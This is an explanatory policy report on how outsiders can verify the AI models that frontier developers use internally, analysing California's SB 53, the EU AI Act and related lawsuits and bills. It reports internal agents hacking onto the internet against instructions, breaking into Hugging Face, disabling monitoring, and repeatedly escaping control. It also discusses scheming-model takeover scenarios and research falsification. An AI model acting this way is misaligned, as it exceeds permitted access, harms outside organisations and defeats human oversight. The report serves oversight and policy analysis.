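# External verification of what frontier AI developers deploy internally

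## Internal deployment and what outsiders can see of it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, use those models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model in its own research, engineering or operations, whether or not the model is released. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rely on it heavily. Verification here means checking a developer's statements about such models against evidence the developer does not fully control.

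The term has a narrower sense in the policy literature. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The wider sense also includes a released model that staff run with different settings. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) excludes tools still under construction and counts a system as deployed once it works and does useful tasks. That boundary is blurry in practice, because a model under test can already produce results that its developer publishes, or do harm elsewhere, as when OpenAI models broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

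### How internal use differs from public release

Writing code is the best-documented internal use of AI. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code, and OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code rose a hundredfold within six months, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. A customer's coding assistant has limited permissions and works through an interface that the developer meters and logs, whereas an internal assistant may read the company's private codebase and write to its experimental code, which can include the code for training the next model.

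An internal research system may launch training runs, analyse the results and call on other AI systems, whereas a public chatbot cannot start a job on the developer's servers. This also creates a different kind of risk, because a deceptive model could falsify some numbers or hide an inconvenient result. Transformer points out that such small acts are hard to catch in research, where nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

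Developers also use models to monitor other models. Even a modest monitoring system matters, because a fault in it affects everything it watches. Stix and colleagues limit their primer to the most capable systems. They think small internal models seldom pose severe risks, but they name monitors as one of the few exceptions.

The safeguards differ too. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and put content filters around them. For research, they often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Staff with the right permissions can also rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools. Kwon and Casper explain that developers allow this because the users are employees, the company controls the environment, and an unrestricted model is more useful. A safety test of the public version may therefore show little about the internal one, even when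 both come from the same underlying model.

### What disappears when there is no product

Outsiders can gather evidence about a public product whether or not its developer cooperates. Users complain about it, academics probe it, journalists write about it and rivals compare it with their own. The developer usually also publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, and outsiders can check the card against the product. None of this happens for a model without outside users. Outsiders learn about such a model only when the company releases information, someone leaks it, or something goes wrong that people outside the company notice.

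Internal deployment also gives outsiders no obvious moment to ask questions. A product has a name and a launch date, and customers want it to stay the same for a while, but staff can continuously retrain an internal system, split it into variants and connect it to other systems, with no natural point at which anybody has to describe it.

In November 2026, it became clearer how much outsiders miss as a result. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and a debate over whether to reserve future models for internal use. The sources are unnamed, so readers cannot check their testimony. Better evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's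 models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at the same pace. The internal models rule that out. Someone who saw only released products could therefore have badly misjudged how fast the field was moving.

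### The model behind 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts and credited them to an "internal frontier model" that nobody outside the company could use. It disclosed a fair amount about the results in an accompanying note, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, along with ten summaries of the model's reasoning and statistics on the problems the model had attempted. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a consumer product.

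OpenAI disclosed much less about the model itself. It posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, but it withheld the model's name and, reportedly, the prompts, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing work behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Of these three, OpenAI disclosed only the computing work, as an estimate in units of a consumer product.

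Outsiders could at least check the mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports, citing Retraction Watch. Lean versions covered about 42% of the main results among the 719 that remained, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A reader who can follow a proof can check it without trusting whoever wrote it. The release gave outsiders no comparable way to check the model. They learned that it existed and could do mathematics, but not whether it also wrote OpenAI's code, what it could reach on OpenAI's network, or who was monitoring it.

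In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a longstanding conjecture in geometry, and that external mathematicians had checked the proof. In July OpenAI disclosed that the same model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them. According to Transformer, the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the event. The proof was correct, but it contained no evidence of what the model had done.

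### Three questions, and two ways for an answer to fail

An outsider who wants to know what a developer runs internally has three things to establish:

- Inventory: which models are running?
- Use: what do they do, and with what permissions?
- Controls: which safeguards apply to them?

Outsiders first need an inventory of a developer's models, because they cannot ask how a model is used if they don't know it exists. If engineers retrain a model every week and keep several variants, someone has to decide when a variant counts as a separate entry. Names can also be unreliable. METR's report on Anthropic covered unreleased systems labelled Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. According to The Indian Express, METR explained that Anthropic had shared these codenames with it but used different ones internally. A reader who found an internal codename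 in a leaked document could not tell which model it referred to.

A developer's declaration in answer to these questions can be incorrect, meaning it states something false, or incomplete, meaning it leaves out something it should cover. Completeness is much harder to establish than correctness.

Suppose a developer declares ten models but runs eleven. An auditor could compare each of the ten entries with server logs and staff accounts and find them all accurate. This would give no evidence about the eleventh model, because every check starts from the list. To test whether the list is complete, the auditor has to start from another source and work back to the list. Financial auditors look for unrecorded sales this way, by tracing shipping records to the ledger.

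For AI models, the equivalent of the shipping records might be a log of every job run on the company's computers. Suppose, for illustration, that the undeclared model accounts for 2% of the jobs and the auditor draws 100 at random. The chance that at least one of them belongs to that model is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. But this depends on the log covering every machine and the developer labelling jobs honestly, so the auditor now has to check whether the log is complete, rather than the list of models. That eventually requires a total that the developer cannot easily alter, such as a count of chips or a supplier's bills.

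The same problem affects use and controls. A developer may list a model but omit one of the tasks it performs, or describe a monitoring system accurately but leave out the accounts exempt from it. Mathematicians could test each of the 722 manuscripts but could not confirm that OpenAI had posed only about 4,000 problems. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight requires information that only oversight could force developers to disclose. They find versions of it in the European and American rules of 2025, some of which do not make clear whether they cover internal use.

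### Reasons for and against outside scrutiny

Stix and colleagues base their case on two scenarios. The first is loss of control to a "scheming" model, by which they mean one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend. If a developer unknowingly used such a model to automate AI research or stand in for its safety researchers, the model could accumulate access and resources while the people in charge believed all was well. In the second scenario, automated research could speed up progress inside one company so sharply that the company gained economic and political power before any government noticed, damaging democratic institutions gradually or abruptly. They argue that competition makes both scenarios more likely, because a company whose AI speeds up its research pulls further ahead and may then prefer to release less.

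They propose what they call targeted transparency, which is far more limited than publishing everything. A developer would write a system card before internal use begins and share it, along with its evaluations and safety measures, with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies.

In 2025 this argument had little evidence behind it. The primer acknowledges that there was no public evidence either way on whether companies ran internal models with minimal scrutiny. The incidents of 2026 have since given some support to the loss-of-control scenario, although a model breaking out of a test falls well short of one quietly corrupting a research programme. The hidden-power scenario remains conjecture. METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but with human researchers still in charge. Anthropic, at least, now accepts the basic premise, and its spokesperson told Mills that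 "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Trade secrecy is the objection to external verification with the most practical weight. Anthropic had a contractual right to redact the public text of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks that worried METR. This is a serious point, but it applies far more to publication than to inspection. METR saw evidence that readers of the public report could not, and McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

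Security is a separate concern, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model. Each outsider with an account on the developer's systems is one more person whom a thief or foreign intelligence service could target. This is a strong objection to letting verifiers handle the weights or log into the machines, but a weak one to giving them documents and interviews.

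Scrutiny also takes money and time. METR's investigation took 11 weeks, and its subject changed during that time. Model 4 finished training in September or October, shortly before the report came out. If every change to an internal model had to wait for an outsider's approval, research would slow considerably. When OpenAI withdrew its misbehaving model for further testing, one employee praised the decision as coming "at expense to internal acceleration", so controls clearly do slow work. Nobody seems to have measured how much more time and money it would take to check those controls.

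The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that American officials already hold broad and ill-defined power over AI companies, with no agency clearly responsible for judging whether a company has kept its commitments and no threshold for failure. An administration could use that power against a company whose models it considered politically biased. This objection is a reason to define a verifier's powers in law, but it doesn't settle whether there should be external verification.

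### Who might do the checking

Unlike other verifiers, a regulator can have the legal power to demand documents and punish false answers. It needs evidence that will hold up in a dispute and staff who can understand that evidence. The US government's testing centre for AI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

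An auditor compares a company's conduct with a written standard, and so needs records and a standard worth applying. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but Transformer notes that they will cover whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is any good. Evaluators such as METR make that broader judgement about risk, which requires deeper access. Anthropic, for example, gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. However, these evaluators need the developer's invitation, and the developer sets the terms.

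A foreign government would have the hardest time verifying a company's internal deployments. It has no legal power over the company and little reason to trust the company's own government, and the company has strong reasons to keep its methods from a rival power. The foreign government therefore needs evidence that is hard to fake and reveals almost nothing else, perhaps only the amount and broad type of computing a site performs.

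The public has no direct access and depends on what the others pass on. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. Citizens can judge such safeguards only through someone who has had inside access, and they need that person to say plainly what he or she could not see or may not repeat. METR had negotiated the right to disclose these limits, and its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

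## California's reports on internal use

Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to report on catastrophic risks from the models they use internally. The requirement comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025. Developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. How much the office learns about unreleased models depends on a few definitions and one loosely worded sentence in the law.

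### Which companies and models the law covers

SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to report on internal use. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, which the law defines as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would need about 29 days to perform that many. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

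Under the revenue test, a company that raised billions from investors and trained very capable models but sold nothing would owe the state no summaries of internal risk, even though all its models were internal. The computing threshold also leaves out small models, including many that developers use to monitor larger ones. It is unclear how to count a small model trained on a large model's outputs, because SB 53 does not mention the computation used to produce those outputs.

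The developer does the counting, and SB 53 gives the state no independent measurement to check it against. Legislators evidently saw this problem, because they told California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, so that someone other than the developer could verify them.

### Why an unreleased model needs no public report

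SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes giving a third party access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model. A developer could therefore use a model throughout its own company, and give METR access to it for testing, without deploying it in the law's sense.

The most informative public document that SB 53 requires is the transparency report, which a developer must publish when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report for the model behind its 722 mathematics manuscripts as long as only its own staff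 used it.

A developer's public "frontier AI framework", which explains how the company manages catastrophic risk, contains some information about internal use. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

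A framework must cover ten subjects, three of which concern unreleased models. The developer must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. It must explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", although SB 53 does not define "extensively". It must also describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering.

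A framework describes procedures, so a reader might learn that a company tests every model before wide internal use, but not which models it has tested or what it found. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty, which encourages companies to keep their commitments but also to word them vaguely.

| Document | What triggers it | Who receives it | Does it cover unreleased models? |
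|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Being a large frontier developer | The public, with redactions | Yes, as general procedure |
| Transparency report | Deployment to a third party | The public, with redactions | No |
| Internal-use summary | An assessment by a large developer | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Yes, if the developer assessed them |
| Incident report | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Yes, if the event meets the definition |

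### What "any assessment" requires

Under section 22757.12(d), when a large frontier developer makes "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its frontier models in-house, it must summarise that assessment for the Office of Emergency Services. The developer must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. The office does not have to approve that schedule.

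On its own, this sentence requires a developer to summarise the assessments it makes, but not to make any. The obligation to assess has to come from the developer's framework. If a company commits in its framework to an assessment before every wide internal launch, it must carry out and summarise each one. If it commits to an assessment only after a model passes some capability threshold, it can use models below that threshold without assessing them, and the state will receive no information about them. A framework that promised no assessments would probably fail to meet the law's requirements, but SB 53 sets no minimum number or depth of assessments and doesn't specify their timing.

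SB 53 specifies what a transparency report must contain, including the languages a model supports, but does not specify the contents of an internal-use summary. The summary need not give the number of models or their names, tasks, permissions or safeguards. A company could assess all its internal models together and send the state one summary of the result.

Suppose a developer runs eleven frontier models internally, assesses ten and summarises those ten assessments accurately. It has met its duty under section 22757.12(d), which requires it to summarise only the assessments it has made. It has broken the law only if its framework promised to assess the eleventh model, and the Office of Emergency Services could not tell from the summary that this model existed. SB 53 also does not require a company with nothing to summarise to say so. If a company sent no summary for a quarter, the office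 could not tell whether it had made no assessments or had withheld them.

The ban on false statements gives some protection against incomplete summaries. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A summary that omitted an internal model could break this rule if it claimed to cover every one, but probably not if it made no claim about its coverage. The office could reduce this problem by asking every company whether its summary covers all the frontier models it uses internally, because a knowingly false "yes" would then be punishable. SB 53 lets the office design the submission system, but it does not clearly oblige companies to answer extra questions.

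SB 53 also never defines "internal use". Its definition of catastrophic risk lists a model's development, storage, use and deployment separately, so a company could argue that a model still being tested is in development and not yet in use, and that the company's summaries need not cover it. The opposite reading is also plausible, since a company that sets a model to work on difficult tasks is using it in the ordinary sense. The distinction matters a lot because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

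California's reporting duty is weaker on inventory than on use or controls. A company could comply by telling the state a great deal about all three, or very little.

### Who reads the summaries and who can check them

The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request documents from public bodies. The legislature justified the exemption by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. An explainer that CNA published on 16 September 2026 says the California law requires companies to disclose their risk assessments to the public. That is roughly right for released models, whose transparency reports contain summaries of the assessments, but wrong for internal use.

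Legislators may not see the summaries either. SB 53 expressly allows the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to share incident reports and employees' reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't expressly allow them to share internal-use summaries. From 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information, but only about incidents. SB 53 doesn't require the office to disclose even how many companies have sent summaries.

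Because the summaries are confidential, companies can include details that they would keep from rivals, but SB 53 gives the office few ways to check what they say. The act requires the office to review developers' incident reports but not their summaries. It gives the office no power to demand the full assessment behind a summary, question the people who wrote it or inspect the company's systems. Developers must keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, but this rule does not cover the assessments behind their confidential summaries.

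The Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, has stronger powers. He can sue and issue investigative subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence. Employees responsible for managing these risks can also report dangers or violations to him with legal protection. But he needs a reason to start investigating, and SB 53 does not set out how he would learn that a company had failed to submit a summary or had left a model out of one.

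### Incident reports and the near-misses they omit

All frontier developers, regardless of revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports. The reporting system must record the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use of a frontier model was involved. The office could use this last detail to count serious failures inside companies, although it does not identify the model.

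SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

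Only the deception category can cover an event that has not yet harmed anyone. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to injury or catastrophe. SB 53's chapter on protecting employees defines a critical safety incident more broadly, including a theft of weights that causes only property damage, but that definition does not apply to the reporting duty.

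The incidents at OpenAI show how much this leaves out. The internal model that hacked its way onto the internet to post benchmark results apparently injured nobody, so the incident would not count as a loss of control under SB 53. It might count as deception, but only if the model had deceived OpenAI and the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that openly breaks through a barrier might not qualify. The exception for tests would not obviously cover the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, not trying to provoke them into deceiving their monitors. But the company would still have to judge that deception had occurred and that it indicated catastrophic risk.

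One argument for a narrow definition is that developers deliberately test models until they fail, so an office that received a report of every failure might miss the few that mattered. But a model that escapes without doing harm has shown much the same weakness as one that escapes and hurts someone, and reporting the harmless escape would give the state time to act.

The 15-day deadline is also weak because it starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report, and it doesn't have to report incidents it never notices. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

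A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty covers missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a court counted each missing quarterly summary as one violation, a company that sent none for a year would owe at most $4 million. For the smallest company in the "large" category, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents, but the penalty section does not apply to them.

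### The first year

The Office of Emergency Services now has a working portal under the state's cybersecurity centre. Its public page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, invites confidential submissions of incident reports and internal-use summaries. For the summaries, the page reproduces the sentence from section 22757.12(d) but provides no template or list of what to include. It gives no figures for either kind of submission, so a visitor cannot tell whether any company has filed a summary. The first annual report on incidents, due from January 2027, may show how the incident rules are working, but it need not cover the summaries.

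Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account of the law in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published on 10 November 2026. They write that governments may entrench bad rules if they regulate too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to help by producing evidence. It leaves companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the reasons for them, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

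This is a good argument for letting companies write their own frameworks. It is less convincing for the internal-use summaries, where the law relies much more on trust than on verification. The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a first step. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also identify basic choices the state still faces, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

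One of the report's writers has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, while a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. The office has gained at least one specialist who has studied the law closely, which matters because its usual work is responding to disasters. However, one appointment does not show that the office can assess a frontier developer's claims.

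OpenAI has changed its position too. It had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after its own models hacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta began California's most forceful attempt to learn about OpenAI's internal models. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

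The suit rests on two general laws that are much older than SB 53. The cover of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, the start of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisances, but not SB 53. The first nine paragraphs, which set out the core of the state's case, do not mention SB 53 or any missing or false internal-use summary.

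The state alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also argues under nuisance law that unsafe testing's potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. At that rate, the state would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach $1 million, the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

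California accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies. SB 53 penalises similar conduct when it concerns catastrophic risk or a published framework. The state probably chose older laws for their remedies. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, whereas California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 could still come into the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, including violations of SB 53.

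California's suit addresses internal deployment, although internal-use reporting is not among its stated grounds. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards from models while training and experimenting with them. It also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is the event in the case closest to SB 53's category of deception against a developer. Whether OpenAI had to report it would depend on what the agents did with that ability and whether they used deception.

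According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that this is the company's own count of such incidents, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Under SB 53's definitions, OpenAI might not have had to report most of these incidents. The state got the number through an investigation that followed a public attack on another company, and it accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The California Department of Justice says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with material that was already public, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties.

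OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. In CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that OpenAI had worked constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to. He also cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. No court has ruled on the allegations.

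If the state's account of the subpoenas is right, the Attorney General has struggled to get a complete list even with legal powers and a known incident to investigate. He would have an even harder time with a model that had caused no public incident.

### What other laws and bills add

SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises the state's banks and insurers. Both measures apply to unreleased models. An earlier version of the bill would have gone further by counting a developer's own use of a model as deployment, but Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated a text closer to California's.

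Unlike California, Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, under its SB 315. If a company promises in its safety plan to assess internal models before wide use, the auditor would have reason to ask for the assessments themselves, whereas California's officials receive only summaries. Asking for them could reveal that a summary misrepresented an assessment, or that an assessment never happened. The auditor might still miss a model that was absent from the company's records, unless they also worked back from computing logs.

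Two California bills from 2025 concern the people who check AI models. As introduced, SB 813 would let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify models. Certification would be voluntary, but developers with certified models would gain some protection against lawsuits over harm. Companies would gain most from certifying products that could injure customers and less from certifying models that only their staff used, although the Hugging Face attack shows that internal models can also harm outsiders. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors, set standards for their independence and give people a way to report misconduct. It would not require audits of internal models, but it would make them more trustworthy if another law required them.

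No general federal rule requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour they discover in testing. CNA explains that other events may trigger a duty to report, such as a breach of personal data or a cybersecurity incident that matters to a public company's investors. A bill pending in September 2026, which its sponsor called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. It would cover many of the harmless near-misses that SB 53 leaves out, and such behaviour can occur in a model that no customer has used. The bill alone would not give the government an inventory of models, because developers would have nothing to report about a model that had never visibly misbehaved. Another Senate proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce seek evidence that AI companies were taking precautions to prevent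 harm, which could give officials a reason to ask about a model before anything went wrong.

A federal reporting law could also reduce what California receives. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate federal rules that are at least as strict as the act's incident requirements, even if those rules do not require companies to report to California. A developer could then choose to meet the state's incident duty by following the federal rules. It would still have to send California its internal-use summaries, because a different section of the act requires them.

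## European Union and United Kingdom rules for unreleased models

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers over frontier developers than California's SB 53 does, but unlike SB 53, it does not explicitly cover models used only in-house. Whether regulators can use those powers on an unreleased model depends on whether using it in-house counts as "placing" it "on the market" or "putting" it "into service", two terms from European product-safety law. Lawyers disagree about this. The United Kingdom has no equivalent law, so its government can study an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

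### Models and systems under the AI Act

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is essentially a set of weights, and a system, such as ChatGPT, combines one or more models with the software, tools and interface needed to do a job. Legislators first wrote the Act for systems and added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

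This history explains a gap in Article 2(1)(a), which sets the Act's scope. The Act applies to companies that place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models the article lists only placing on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", which fairly describes internal deployment. Placing a model on the market means making it available on the Union market for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", even if nobody pays for it.

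A developer that keeps its model in-house can therefore argue that it has placed nothing on the market. This matters because the Act's main duties for frontier AI, such as assessing severe risks and reporting incidents, apply to models. Covering only the system built around the model would achieve little, because most rules for systems concern sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit, which do not include writing software.

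Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act strengthens the developer's argument because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a literal reading, this exclusion could apply indefinitely to a model that never reaches the market.

### Arguments for covering internal models

An internal OpenAI research model played the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. After the attack, Andrš (2026) warned companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* against assuming that in-house models fall outside the EU AI Act. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, sets out the legal arguments in detail.

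A developer that gave its European staff access to a model might be placing it on the market if "commercial activity" is read broadly. The Commission's guide to product rules defines commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation uses a similar phrase to cover a trader's use of goods in its own business. But Pistillo concedes that the broad reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and removes most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

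His better argument comes from recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. If a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". An internal model can do little useful engineering or research without tools, permissions and computing power, and a developer that supplies them has built a system. On this reading, the Act would cover most of the internal models that matter and exclude only those not yet in use.

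Pistillo also points out that the opposite reading would produce a strange result. The Act would apply to an internal system built on a narrow, specialised model but not to one built on the developer's most powerful general model. This is only weak evidence of what legislators intended, because they added the rules for models late and could easily have left an inconsistency.

### The exception for internal processes

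Recital 97 also provides the strongest argument against coverage. It exempts a developer's own model from the duties for models if the developer uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The law firm Weil's *are you a gpai model provider* therefore advises that the Act generally does not apply to a model used only internally, but that a company becomes a provider if the model fails either condition. Another firm, Freshfields, lists use for internal processes among the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, along with offering it through a cloud service.

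EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but do not let recitals override them. The rule that a built-in model counts as marketed and the exception for internal processes both come from recital 97. A court that gave the recital little weight would therefore weaken each side's best argument and rely on Article 2(1)(a), whose wording favours the developer.

If courts apply the exception, whether a model is exempt will depend on what it does. A large internal model that monitors a public chatbot for dangerous requests is probably essential to that service. A model that analyses customers' private messages affects their rights. The model behind OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts could well be exempt if it did nothing else, since no customer's service depended on it.

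The Act also has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, by comparison with the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats research as scientific when it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study deception would qualify, but a general model that speeds up the development of commercial AI would not. The comparison is reasonable but not decisive. Other scholars look to the EU's data-protection law, whose recitals give scientific research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work.

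Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. Pistillo thinks this exemption ends once internal deployment begins, as do Kwon and Casper. Their view is persuasive for a model that engineers use daily as a coding assistant, but it is less clear that the exemption ends for a model that produces useful results during months of testing.

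### A model that writes code for a European product

Suppose an American developer trains a general-purpose model using 3 × 10^25 computing operations but never releases it. The developer's engineers use the model to write accounting software, which the developer sells in Europe.

The first duty, to notify the Commission, could arise during training. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the whole European market, once its training takes more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and the cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier would reach it in under three days. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission also considers that a model's lifecycle, and the duties that come with it, start with the main training run, as Arnold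 & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains. But a developer that never plans to release the model would probably cite the research exemptions and send no notice.

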